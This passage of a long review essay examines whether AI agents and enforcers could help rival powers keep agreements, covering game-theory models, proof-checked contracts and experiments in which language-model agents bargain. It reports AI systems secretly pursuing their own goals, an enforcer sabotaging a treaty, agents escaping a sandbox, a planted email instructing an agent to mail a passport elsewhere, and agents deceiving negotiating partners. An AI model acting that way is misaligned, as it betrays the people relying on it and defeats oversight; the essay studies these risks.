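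The idea has several predecessors. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed how rival powers with advanced AI might unite by treaty, and how the technology could make such treaties easier to enforce. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by advanced AI, it could pursue its original goals for millions of years. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has an ending in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor to keep the peace. Both systems secretly have their own goals, and the successor serves a compromise between those goals instead of either country's interests. Joint training might therefore protect the two countries from each other but not from the AI systems.

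*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that inspecting a network doesn't show how it will behave, that one side could subtly sabotage the training, and that every method of checking must itself be checked. But it argues that rivals need only enough assurance to make the agreement better than the alternative.

Suppose the enforcer in the example works with probability *r*, and that if it fails, B offers A only 0.05 next year. With a split of 0.6 to A each year, A expects 0.6 + 0.6*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*). This is more than 1.15, A's payoff from war, only if *r* is above 0.91. If A instead takes the whole first prize and B owes only 0.2 of the second, A still gets 1.2 when the enforcer works, but *r* has to be only a little above two-thirds. Rivals can therefore manage with a less reliable enforcer if the side losing power gets most of its share early.

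These figures hold only if a failed enforcer does nothing, but a sabotaged enforcer could turn its weapons on A. If A lost 1 next year from such an attack, cancelling out the first prize, *r* would have to be above 0.96 even with the early payment.

The post also argues that rivals will accept some remaining doubt because war is so much worse than a settlement. This argument is of limited help. If a war reduced each side's payoff by 0.3, A would get only 0.9 by fighting, and B could keep the peace without an enforcer by handing over the first prize. In this example, rivals need an enforcer most when the stronger side can win with small losses, perhaps through a sudden cyberattack, and then A has little to lose by rejecting an enforcer it doubts.

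The enforcer may also not exist yet when A has to decide whether to attack. If *r* is the chance that it will be ready before power shifts, then even with the early payment, A should wait only if *r* is above two-thirds. The post acknowledges that faster change makes promises harder to trust, and that one side may gain a decisive lead before a deal is possible, but it predicts that higher stakes will push rivals to negotiate. A reader replied that the fear of losing everything could instead drive them to attack. The reader asked for an argument that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases this danger, but the post doesn't give one.

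It does suggest that agreements could start small and grow. Leaders might also come to trust AI systems that already run much of their armed forces. Both ideas seem plausible, but they take time, and a government that expects to be outgunned within months doesn't have it.

### How reliable would the enforcer have to be?

The enforcer in the example makes only one decision, but a treaty might require thousands. If an enforcer breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its decisions, and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions is 63 per cent.

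Most of these violations might be harmless. But if any one of them could hurt A as badly as the sabotaged enforcer would, A would prefer war unless the total risk was below about 4 per cent. Under a treaty involving 1,000 decisions, the enforcer could then break the rules in no more than about one decision in 25,000.

An enforcer could also misjudge its situation. If it mistook a real crisis for an exercise, it could start a war. Language models can react very differently to the same evidence, as Bottazzi and Park found when they gave ten models the same attestation results.

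An AI system charged with enforcing a treaty might deliberately enforce it badly if training had left the system with goals that conflicted with the treaty. A state that relied on such a system for protection might not discover the problem until the other side attacked.

Developers might reduce these risks by training a system only to enforce one treaty, but nobody has shown that such a system would be reliable enough to control weapons.

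### Proving that each action is allowed

Another approach is to let an AI agent do only what it can prove the agreement allows. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that work for people and companies. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract, however the outside world responds. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

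In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has four main terms.

- The agent can spend at most €2,000, including fees.
- It can send the family's passport only to the consulate.
- It can book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The Airlock holds a separate €300 fee. It pays the agency when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, it refunds the family.

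The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, and asks again, but the contract keeps the first answer. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books one night for €900, which leaves €1,100 for the other two.

Later, the agent gets an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. It tries, but the Airlock blocks it because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the trick or have information about the hotel's commission.

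The method works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent, which nobody has to trust, does the harder work of finding the proof. The parties also don't have to foresee every harmful action and write a rule against it. Under the €2,000 budget, for example, the agent can make payments of any size in any order, as long as it proves that each one keeps the total within the limit.

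Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment while the contract runs, even if the agent is malicious, and they provide a version of the proofs that a computer can check. But the result depends on assumptions about everything around the agent. The table gives examples of what could go wrong with the travel contract and with a similar treaty limiting AI training.

| What the parties must trust | Failure in the travel contract | Failure in a treaty |
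|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A false proof lets the agent overspend | A false proof lets a banned training run start |
| The description of each tool covers all its effects | A hotel adds a fee that nobody expected | A permitted job also improves a banned model |
| The records match the world | The log shows a booking that the hotel doesn't have | A faulty meter reports too little computing |
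| The terms cover what the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates | The treaty limits training but allows a state to steal a finished model |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent emails the passport directly | A government trains the model on other computers |

The most capable agents may be especially hard to confine, because they might find weaknesses in the Airlock that its designers missed. The parties would also use attestation to check which software the Airlock was running, but recent attacks have shown that some attestations can be forged.

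Some terms can't be expressed as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties appoint an "expert" to judge these terms, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to accept its verdict. The hotel could write its description to win a favourable verdict. The parties can test the expert on misleading examples and limit repeated requests, but the proofs can't show that its judgement is sound.

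Treaties are full of terms that require judgement. An enforcer might have to decide whether troops near a border are on exercise or preparing to invade, or whether a missile system is defensive. It could prove that the treaty allows a response to an invasion, but the proof would be only as reliable as the judgement that an invasion had begun. Proofs are better suited to limits that machines can measure, such as how much computing power a data centre uses.

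The Airlock can also control only what the parties hand over to it. It can withhold the €300 because the family has already deposited the money. A government that kept its weapons and computers outside the Airlock could ignore it. Proof-carrying contracts might make an AI enforcer safer to use, but rivals would still have to hand over something valuable enough to make the agreement binding.

### Deposits and hostages

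B could try to solve this by leaving a deposit, but a deposit taken from the prize wouldn't work. Suppose B sets aside 0.2 of this year's prize, to get back next year if it keeps its promise. A gets only 0.8 this year, so it needs more than 0.35 next year to prefer peace. B would then gain by breaking its promise and offering A the usual 0.05, because it would save at least 0.3 and lose only the 0.2 deposit. A larger deposit doesn't help, because it increases what B owes next year by the same amount.

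B has to offer something else as security, and it doesn't have to be useful to A. If A takes the whole first prize and B owes 0.2 next year, B would save 0.15 by breaking its promise. A could deter B from doing so if it were able to destroy something B values at more than 0.15. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* describes a similar arrangement for American allies who fear losing access to advanced AI. If the United States cut them off, they could destroy its data centres. Davidson credits the AI Futures Project with the idea and mentions a related one, which is to put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

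The threat may not be believable, because once the United States has broken the deal, its allies gain little by destroying the data centres and risk retaliation. They could make the switch automatic, but then a false alarm could set it off. The allies could also threaten to use the switch unless the United States gave them more than it had promised.

### Sharing technology to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a pact that needs no enforcer. In a race to develop a powerful and risky technology, such as an AI system that would give its owner a decisive advantage, the leader shares some of its other discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology.

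The leader may be unable to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, because the laggard can't count on the payments continuing. Suppose that winning is worth 100, the laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and racing costs it 5. Racing is then worth 15 to the laggard, so the leader offers it 20, in four yearly payments of 5. If the laggard accepted, a year without research would cut its chance of winning to 2 per cent. Racing would then lose it 3 on average, so the leader would no longer need to pay it to stay out, and would stop. The laggard refuses the offer because it can foresee that it would receive only 5 for giving up something worth 15.

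Paying all 20 in advance doesn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race. If the laggard's chance of winning stays at about 20 per cent, the leader has as much reason to keep the agreement next year as it does now. In Powell's account, rivals fight because power is about to shift and nothing can bind the side that gains. This agreement avoids that problem by slowing the shift.

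Sharing discoveries can also make the technology safer. The leader has already tested what it shares, so the laggard doesn't repeat the leader's mistakes, and the two don't spend money making the same discoveries twice.

Stafford and Trager find that when being first is worth a great deal, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A laggard far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share, and one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up.

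In extensions of the model, some pacts survive even when neither side can be sure that the other is complying. Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader can often hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, which makes secrecy expensive. This argument is less reassuring for military research and for AI models that a company uses only internally.

Stafford and Trager's main historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow rapidly within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them, though they acknowledge that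 protection by nuclear-armed allies also held some countries back.

Critics of the treaty argue that civilian help has also spread knowledge useful for making weapons. This problem could be worse with AI, because a discovery that improves a medical model may also improve a military one. The leading power would have to share enough to keep the lagging one in the pact without giving it the technology the pact was meant to restrict.

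The pact also depends on the race remaining unfinished. If the leader reaches the decisive technology first, its rival can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader has no further reason to share.

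## What happens when today's AI agents bargain and sign contracts?

Researchers can put AI agents into small games where software enforces every agreement, though they can't run a trial treaty between rival powers to see whether AI would keep it from collapsing. The games remove the problem of enforcement, which great powers find hardest. The agents are language models that read the rules in their instructions and play for points. Even with perfect enforcement, they often miss deals that are possible in theory.

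### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The six played four games in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions.

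One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A game about contributing to a shared fund poses the same problem for three players. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives that amount minus $2. Each wants to undercut the other by a dollar, and if both reason this way, both name $2.

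In theory, four kinds of arrangement can restore cooperation. The simplest is to repeat the game. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, and both players cooperate until one defects, then defect for good. The game lasts five rounds on average, so a player who keeps cooperating gets 2 points a round and expects 10 in total. A player who defects at once gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.

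A mediator can do the same in a single round. Players can let it move for them, and they know in advance that it will cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. If A has delegated, B gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. A contract works by requiring payments between the players. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, a lone defector keeps only 1 of its 3 points, and each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

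In a reputation system, players meet new partners each round but can see how those partners have behaved. But a player punishes a defector by defecting, which looks bad on the punisher's own record. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also tried a fuller system, which shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

They proved that each of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided the repeated games are likely enough to continue. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't show that agents will cooperate. The table shows the agents' actual payoffs, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

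| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller system | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simpler system | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the games. Without an arrangement, then, owners can't count on their agents to cooperate with strangers, at least when the agents are instructed to score points.

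The last column shows a calculation of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal numbers of each model and then, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more than average. The models themselves did not learn. This process drove out the cooperators when there was no arrangement, but when there was one, it drove out the models that played badly, especially GPT-4o. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best move, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

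Much of the shortfall under mediators and contracts therefore came from weak players. Contracts did better than mediators in the original mix because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator but usually accepted a contract. The agents had to write and vote on the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, and one good draft was often enough for everyone. In a real market, though, selection works only if owners notice that their agent is losing and replace it.

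The reputation results are more worrying, because agents that trade in an open market will constantly meet strangers. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record at all, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs. Giving the models more history made things worse, perhaps because they handle long records poorly.

### Contracts in code and contracts in words

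Tewolde and colleagues' contracts covered a single choice. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a longer game, CT-Bench, in which a promise comes due several moves after the players make it. Two agents cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. An agent earns 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip. Together, the two can earn at most 140 points.

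On some boards, each player can finish alone; on others, each needs two chips from the other; and on a third kind, only Red can finish alone. In the main version of the game, players promise to use their own chips for some of each other's later steps, rather than swap chips. Nothing forces them to keep these promises. Across six models, agents broke 32 per cent of the promises that came due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

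Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In the coded version, another language model turned the agreed terms into a list of squares that named who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list. Software then made the payments, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. The average joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum (from about 108 points to 125).

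In the plain-English version, which had no list, the judging model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether it covered the move. On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with plain-English contracts.

Plain-English and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four payments between them, so they still had to arrange the rest during play. After signing a coded contract, they proposed an average of 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted after a plain-English one. Agents that turned down a trade cited their contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time with plain-English contracts and 74 per cent with coded ones. They seem to have treated a vague agreement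 as if it covered everything, whereas a list of squares made the gaps easier to see.

Contracts written in code have the advantage on a small board where nothing unexpected happens. But Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may work less well when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

When only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. Red should have been able to gain too, by charging for its help. Suppose each player could score 70 by taking a shortest route, but Blue needs one red chip to complete its own. Red could pay for that step if Blue paid for two of Red's. Red would then score 75 and Blue 65, instead of 70 and zero without a deal. To find this deal, Red has to see that Blue's payment would open a route through blue squares that is better than Red's original one. Without contracts,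 no model reached a result on any of these boards in which both players scored more than they would have alone, and such results were still rare with contracts.

Wyse and colleagues also tried contracts in which the players promised each other a share of their finishing points. These contracts made it easy to reward Red for its help, but the terms were often lopsided. On boards where only Blue needed help, just one player was due to receive any points in 39 per cent of cases, and in 74 per cent with the Qwen models.

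Each model in CT-Bench played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board once per contract type. The larger limitation of both studies is that nobody could escape a contract. Games like these can show whether agents understand a commitment and draft a useful one, but not whether anyone could make it binding outside the game, where a firm can hide its assets and a government can ignore a judge.

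### Agents that read each other's programs

Programs can make conditional promises to each other without an outside enforcer, as long as each side can read the other's code and be sure that it will run. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

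The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and comments. It was still right 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy, raising the score of Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40 per cent (worse than a coin toss) to 80 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

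At 88 per cent accuracy, a model misreads about one program in eight, and the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to fool an AI reader. A rival could test many versions of its program and submit one that the other side's model misreads. The question was also easier than the one a wary player would ask, which is whether the program will cooperate with *my* program and keep doing so when it could gain by betrayal.

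Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had agents write programs against each other, using the model Kimi K2. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. In each of ten stages, two agents wrote programs that played ten rounds on their behalf. Before writing the next version, each could read the other's last program. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains 1 point by collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

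The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead. They took some points from the cooperative agents but did not finish far ahead of their opponents. Many of the cooperative agents' programs contained defences against something in the opponent's previous version.

The researchers then calculated which agents would spread if successful types multiplied. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from any starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start.

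These results only weakly support the theory of program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage, then relied more on how their opponents had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which works in any repeated game and doesn't require reading code. A harder test would have the agents play only once, so that a program could learn about its opponent only by reading its code.

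### How often do agents miss a deal?

The players in all these games knew each other's payoffs, but real negotiators usually don't. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some worthwhile trades will then fail if both sides bluff whenever bluffing helps them. Bergemann and colleagues' study included about 10,000 negotiations in which some price suited both sides. As buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 86 per cent of them and o3 closed 98 per cent, with the other models in between.

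As a seller, o3 bargained hard but still closed a deal 96 per cent of the time. It opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then came down quickly.

In the remaining 5,000 negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. On average, sellers agreed to a loss in at most 2.3 per cent of these. But against o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 per cent, although both had been instructed not to. A strong negotiator can evidently push a weaker one into a deal that is worse for it than no deal.

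In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a more complicated bargain. A buyer and a seller must agree on both a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand for the product will be high or low. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the main comparison, where each model faced a copy of itself, the pairs reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible value.

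The AI agents bargained for about three rounds, where ideal players would need 1.25. Liang and Xu's instructions penalised delay, so only 66 per cent of the value was left. The loss would matter if a person had to approve every offer, but probably not if two agents could exchange offers in seconds.

Older and smaller models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and zero for the best. Owners of weaker agents could prevent most of these losses with ordinary software that calculates the profit and blocks a loss-making contract before the agent signs it.

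The choice of AI developer also affected how the value was split. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 70 per cent of the value with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. A firm could therefore lose a good part of its share for reasons unrelated to its bargaining position.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is about bargainers who make the best use of what they know, which today's agents often don't do, so these high agreement rates don't contradict it.

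### Lies that don't pay

*Used Car Salesbots?* shows how poorly AI agents can use an information advantage. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggled with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both the buyer's and the seller's price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range containing its opponent's. Another model rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the opponent even at its own expense.

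The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, roughly the level of claims that are misleading but technically true. One seller who could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". The uninformed agents were fairly trusting, scoring between 2.3 and 2.7 on a similar scale, where 3 means an agent tends to believe claims without pushing back.

Yet the uninformed side usually got the better price. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the buyer kept 70 per cent of the surplus. Standard theory predicts the reverse, because a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can hold out for nearly that much.

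The offers suggest why. An uninformed agent began near the favourable end of the range it had seen, and in about two-thirds of trials its first offer was beyond what the opponent could accept. Its lack of information had much the same effect as committing to a tough position. The informed agent had information showing that a deal was possible, and it settled for less than it could have had. For now, an owner might therefore do better by not telling an agent everything about the other side.

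Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the researchers had chosen the ranges so that a deal was always possible. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents divide the gains from a deal than about how often they fail to reach one.

### What training for profit does

These weaknesses may not last, because developers can train agents to bargain harder. The same researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own profit. The trained sellers got much higher prices, and with one training method the average price was more than the untrained buyer could afford, so the buyer lost money. The trained sellers' honesty also fell by up to 0.72 points on the four-point scale, although the training did not reward deception.

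When the researchers trained the buyer and seller together, both learned to press harder instead of settling on an even split, and sellers did so more effectively than buyers. The pair closed fewer deals, and the total value of their trades fell by up to 14 per cent of the available surplus. Bargaining theory gives reason to fear this pattern, in which agents get better at claiming value but create less of it together.

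Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen models of two sizes in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but usually made them walk away more often. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97 per cent of the possible deals before this training and only 49 per cent afterwards. Even if it kept two-thirds of the surplus in those deals, its average gain across all negotiations fell.

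The researchers then rewarded the models for results against GPT-4.1. The larger model again closed 99 per cent of possible deals, but its share fell almost to its starting level. The reward explains much of this. Walking away always scored zero for profit, as did a loss-making deal, while other deals could score above zero, so the models learned to close deals. After this stage, the smaller model accepted losses as a seller in 6.5 per cent of the hopeless negotiations against o3-mini, up from 0.25 per cent after imitation.

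It is not clear why training for profit destroyed deals in one team's experiment and restored them in the other's. One likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was a fixed opponent, so a model could learn what it would accept, whereas two agents that train together can each respond to the other's toughness by getting tougher. If so, training two agents together is closer to a world in which every firm keeps improving its negotiator. However, both experiments used small models, and larger ones might learn that an impossible demand earns nothing.

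### Newer models and real goods

The experiments with contracts and programs used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well draft better contracts. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in trade, haggling and auctions, but without contracts. They varied how much true information each agent got about the others. In trade and haggling, the agents could also talk to each other, and some of their claims were misleading. In one trade, GPT-5.1 claimed that no exchange would benefit both sides, but a Gemini model challenged this and secured the best exchange available.

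Agents often did worse when they had more information. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The rules matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. When agents knew only who valued the goods more and whose costs were lower, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97 per cent. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64 and 62 per cent.

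The agents still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but then asked for too much. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may bid 50, and they lose a trade that would have gained them 40 in total. Sharing this information while leaving the price open can show each side more clearly how much it could demand. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices avoid this problem because they reveal the information and settle the terms together.

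The effect of exact information depended on the model and the task. When agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain by less than they reduced the other side's. With ten kinds of goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models, because a good exchange was harder to find without it.

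Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew both sides' exact values and aimed for the largest total gain that both sides would accept. It found nearly the best possible exchanges, in markets where direct negotiation did better with less information. That is encouraging for AI mediation, but this mediator didn't have to learn the values from people who might gain by lying.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025. About seventy employees told Claude agents what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, then let them negotiate on their own. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Liang and Xu note that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The goods and money were real,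 but colleagues have good reason to honour their deals with one another, so the market is weak evidence about rivals who might break theirs.

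## Can a greater power to commit make conflict more likely?

Agents that can bind themselves to promises can also bind themselves to demands and threats. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a bargainer can win by giving up the freedom to back down. Leskelä mentions the usual example from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash.

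Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each sends either a modest or a demanding delegate. A modest delegate asks for 50 but accepts less under pressure, while a demanding one insists on 70.

| | B modest | B high |
|---|---|---|
| **A modest** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
| **A high** | A gets 70, B gets 30 | A loses 20, B loses 20 |

If A visibly commits to demanding 70 first, B can get 30 by giving way or lose 20 by fighting, so B gives way. But if both commit to demanding 70 before either sees the other's commitment, they fight. Better commitment technology makes this worse because neither can back out once the mistake is obvious.

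### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents could rush into commitments that lead to conflict. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent makes threats when the victim is likely to yield, and usually yields to credible threats itself. These agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, while it can still influence the others.

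In the demand game, an agent would accept a large risk of conflict to avoid committing second. Suppose A expects that if it waits, B will commit to 70 and leave it with 30. If A commits now, it gets 70 if B is still undecided, but loses 20 if B has already committed without A seeing it. A does better to commit now as long as it thinks the chance of conflict is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If B reasons the same way at the same moment, conflict is certain. A larger loss from conflict would make them more cautious, but even if each lost 200, A would accept a risk of almost 15 per cent.

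Agents that only want to deter bullies can end up in the same position. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands, but they define fairness differently. One uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

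Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power. A can use all of them, but B can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 and B 37.5, so that each gets 62.5 per cent of the most it could use. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, A thinks it is entitled to 62.5, but B has committed to fight anyone who demands more than 50.

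One objection is that people rarely carry out threats that would hurt them too, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. A powerful system may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, only that the stakes justified much more thought.

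### Promises of payment can backfire too

Offers of money can also spoil cooperation if each side makes them on its own, even though they seem safer than threats. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied players who can promise each other payments that depend on how they act. The players know all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing, and every promise is binding. They still often fail to reach the best joint outcome, although Coase's reasoning suggests that they should.

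In the main example, two people each decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gains 2. If only one does, the contributor loses 1 and the other gains 4. So neither contributes, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

They could fix this if each promised to pay 2 to the other for contributing. But if B makes that promise, A can do better by promising to pay B 1.1 for each contribution, whether A or B makes it. A then does best by contributing nothing, while B does best by contributing. A ends up with 2.9 and B with 0.1, so the total falls from 4 to 3.

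B could use the same trick. Each player can get almost 3 by manipulating the other, provided the other promises nothing. But they have at most 4 to share, so cooperation can't give both of them that much. Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient. They also describe a game with an equilibrium in which each player gets 2 without any promises. Adding the power to make promises destroys that equilibrium.

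These promises are one-sided, unlike the contracts that AI agents negotiated and approved together in the experiments. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that institutions could help by restricting the side payments people may offer or by giving a third party the power to settle the terms.

### Commitments made before the talks begin

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) shows how AI agents could fight even in a model that leaves out Fearon's two main causes of war, private information and promises that nobody can trust.

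Two agents, A and B, each choose a program to bargain for them over a resource. Each program reports its demands and what it will do if the talks fail, and can take the other program into account. A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. If the final demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If they are incompatible, for example because A's program locks in a demand for 50 per cent and B's locks in 70, each agent takes its outside option, which could be war.

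Before the talks, neither agent knows which program the other will use. An agent can make a partial commitment then, such as a promise never to accept less than half, and choose the rest of its program later. It could also hand its remaining decisions to a successor with particular goals. Or it could wait, think and develop better ways to commit.

The agents also control what they learn about each other. They might use a server they both trust to check each other's commitments, but either can stop checking. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. B might commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that A will see this and adjust. If A shows that it has stopped checking, B has less to gain from committing early. But B may stop checking too, and then each can commit to a high demand without knowing that the other has done the same.

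Many game theorists would predict the result by finding an equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the demand game, each side demands 70 with probability 2/7. High and modest demands then have the same expected payoff, about 44.3 (70 − 90 × 2/7 and 50 − 20 × 2/7), so neither side gains by changing its choice. The game also has two equilibria in which one side always demands 70 and the other always makes the modest demand.

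DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach any of these. Suppose each thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other will demand 70. Each then expects 61 from a high demand and 48 from a modest one, so both demand 70 and both lose 20. Each has made the best choice given its mistaken belief about the other.

The model has only two agents. It leaves out their reputations with others, which might restrain them in practice, and their developers, who could train them to be more cooperative.

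### Would conditional promises prevent a collision?

AI agents don't have to lock in rigid demands. A delegate could instead promise to accept 50 from any delegate that would do the same. The two sides would still have to settle on a split, though, because the commitment folk theorem allows lopsided splits as well as even ones.

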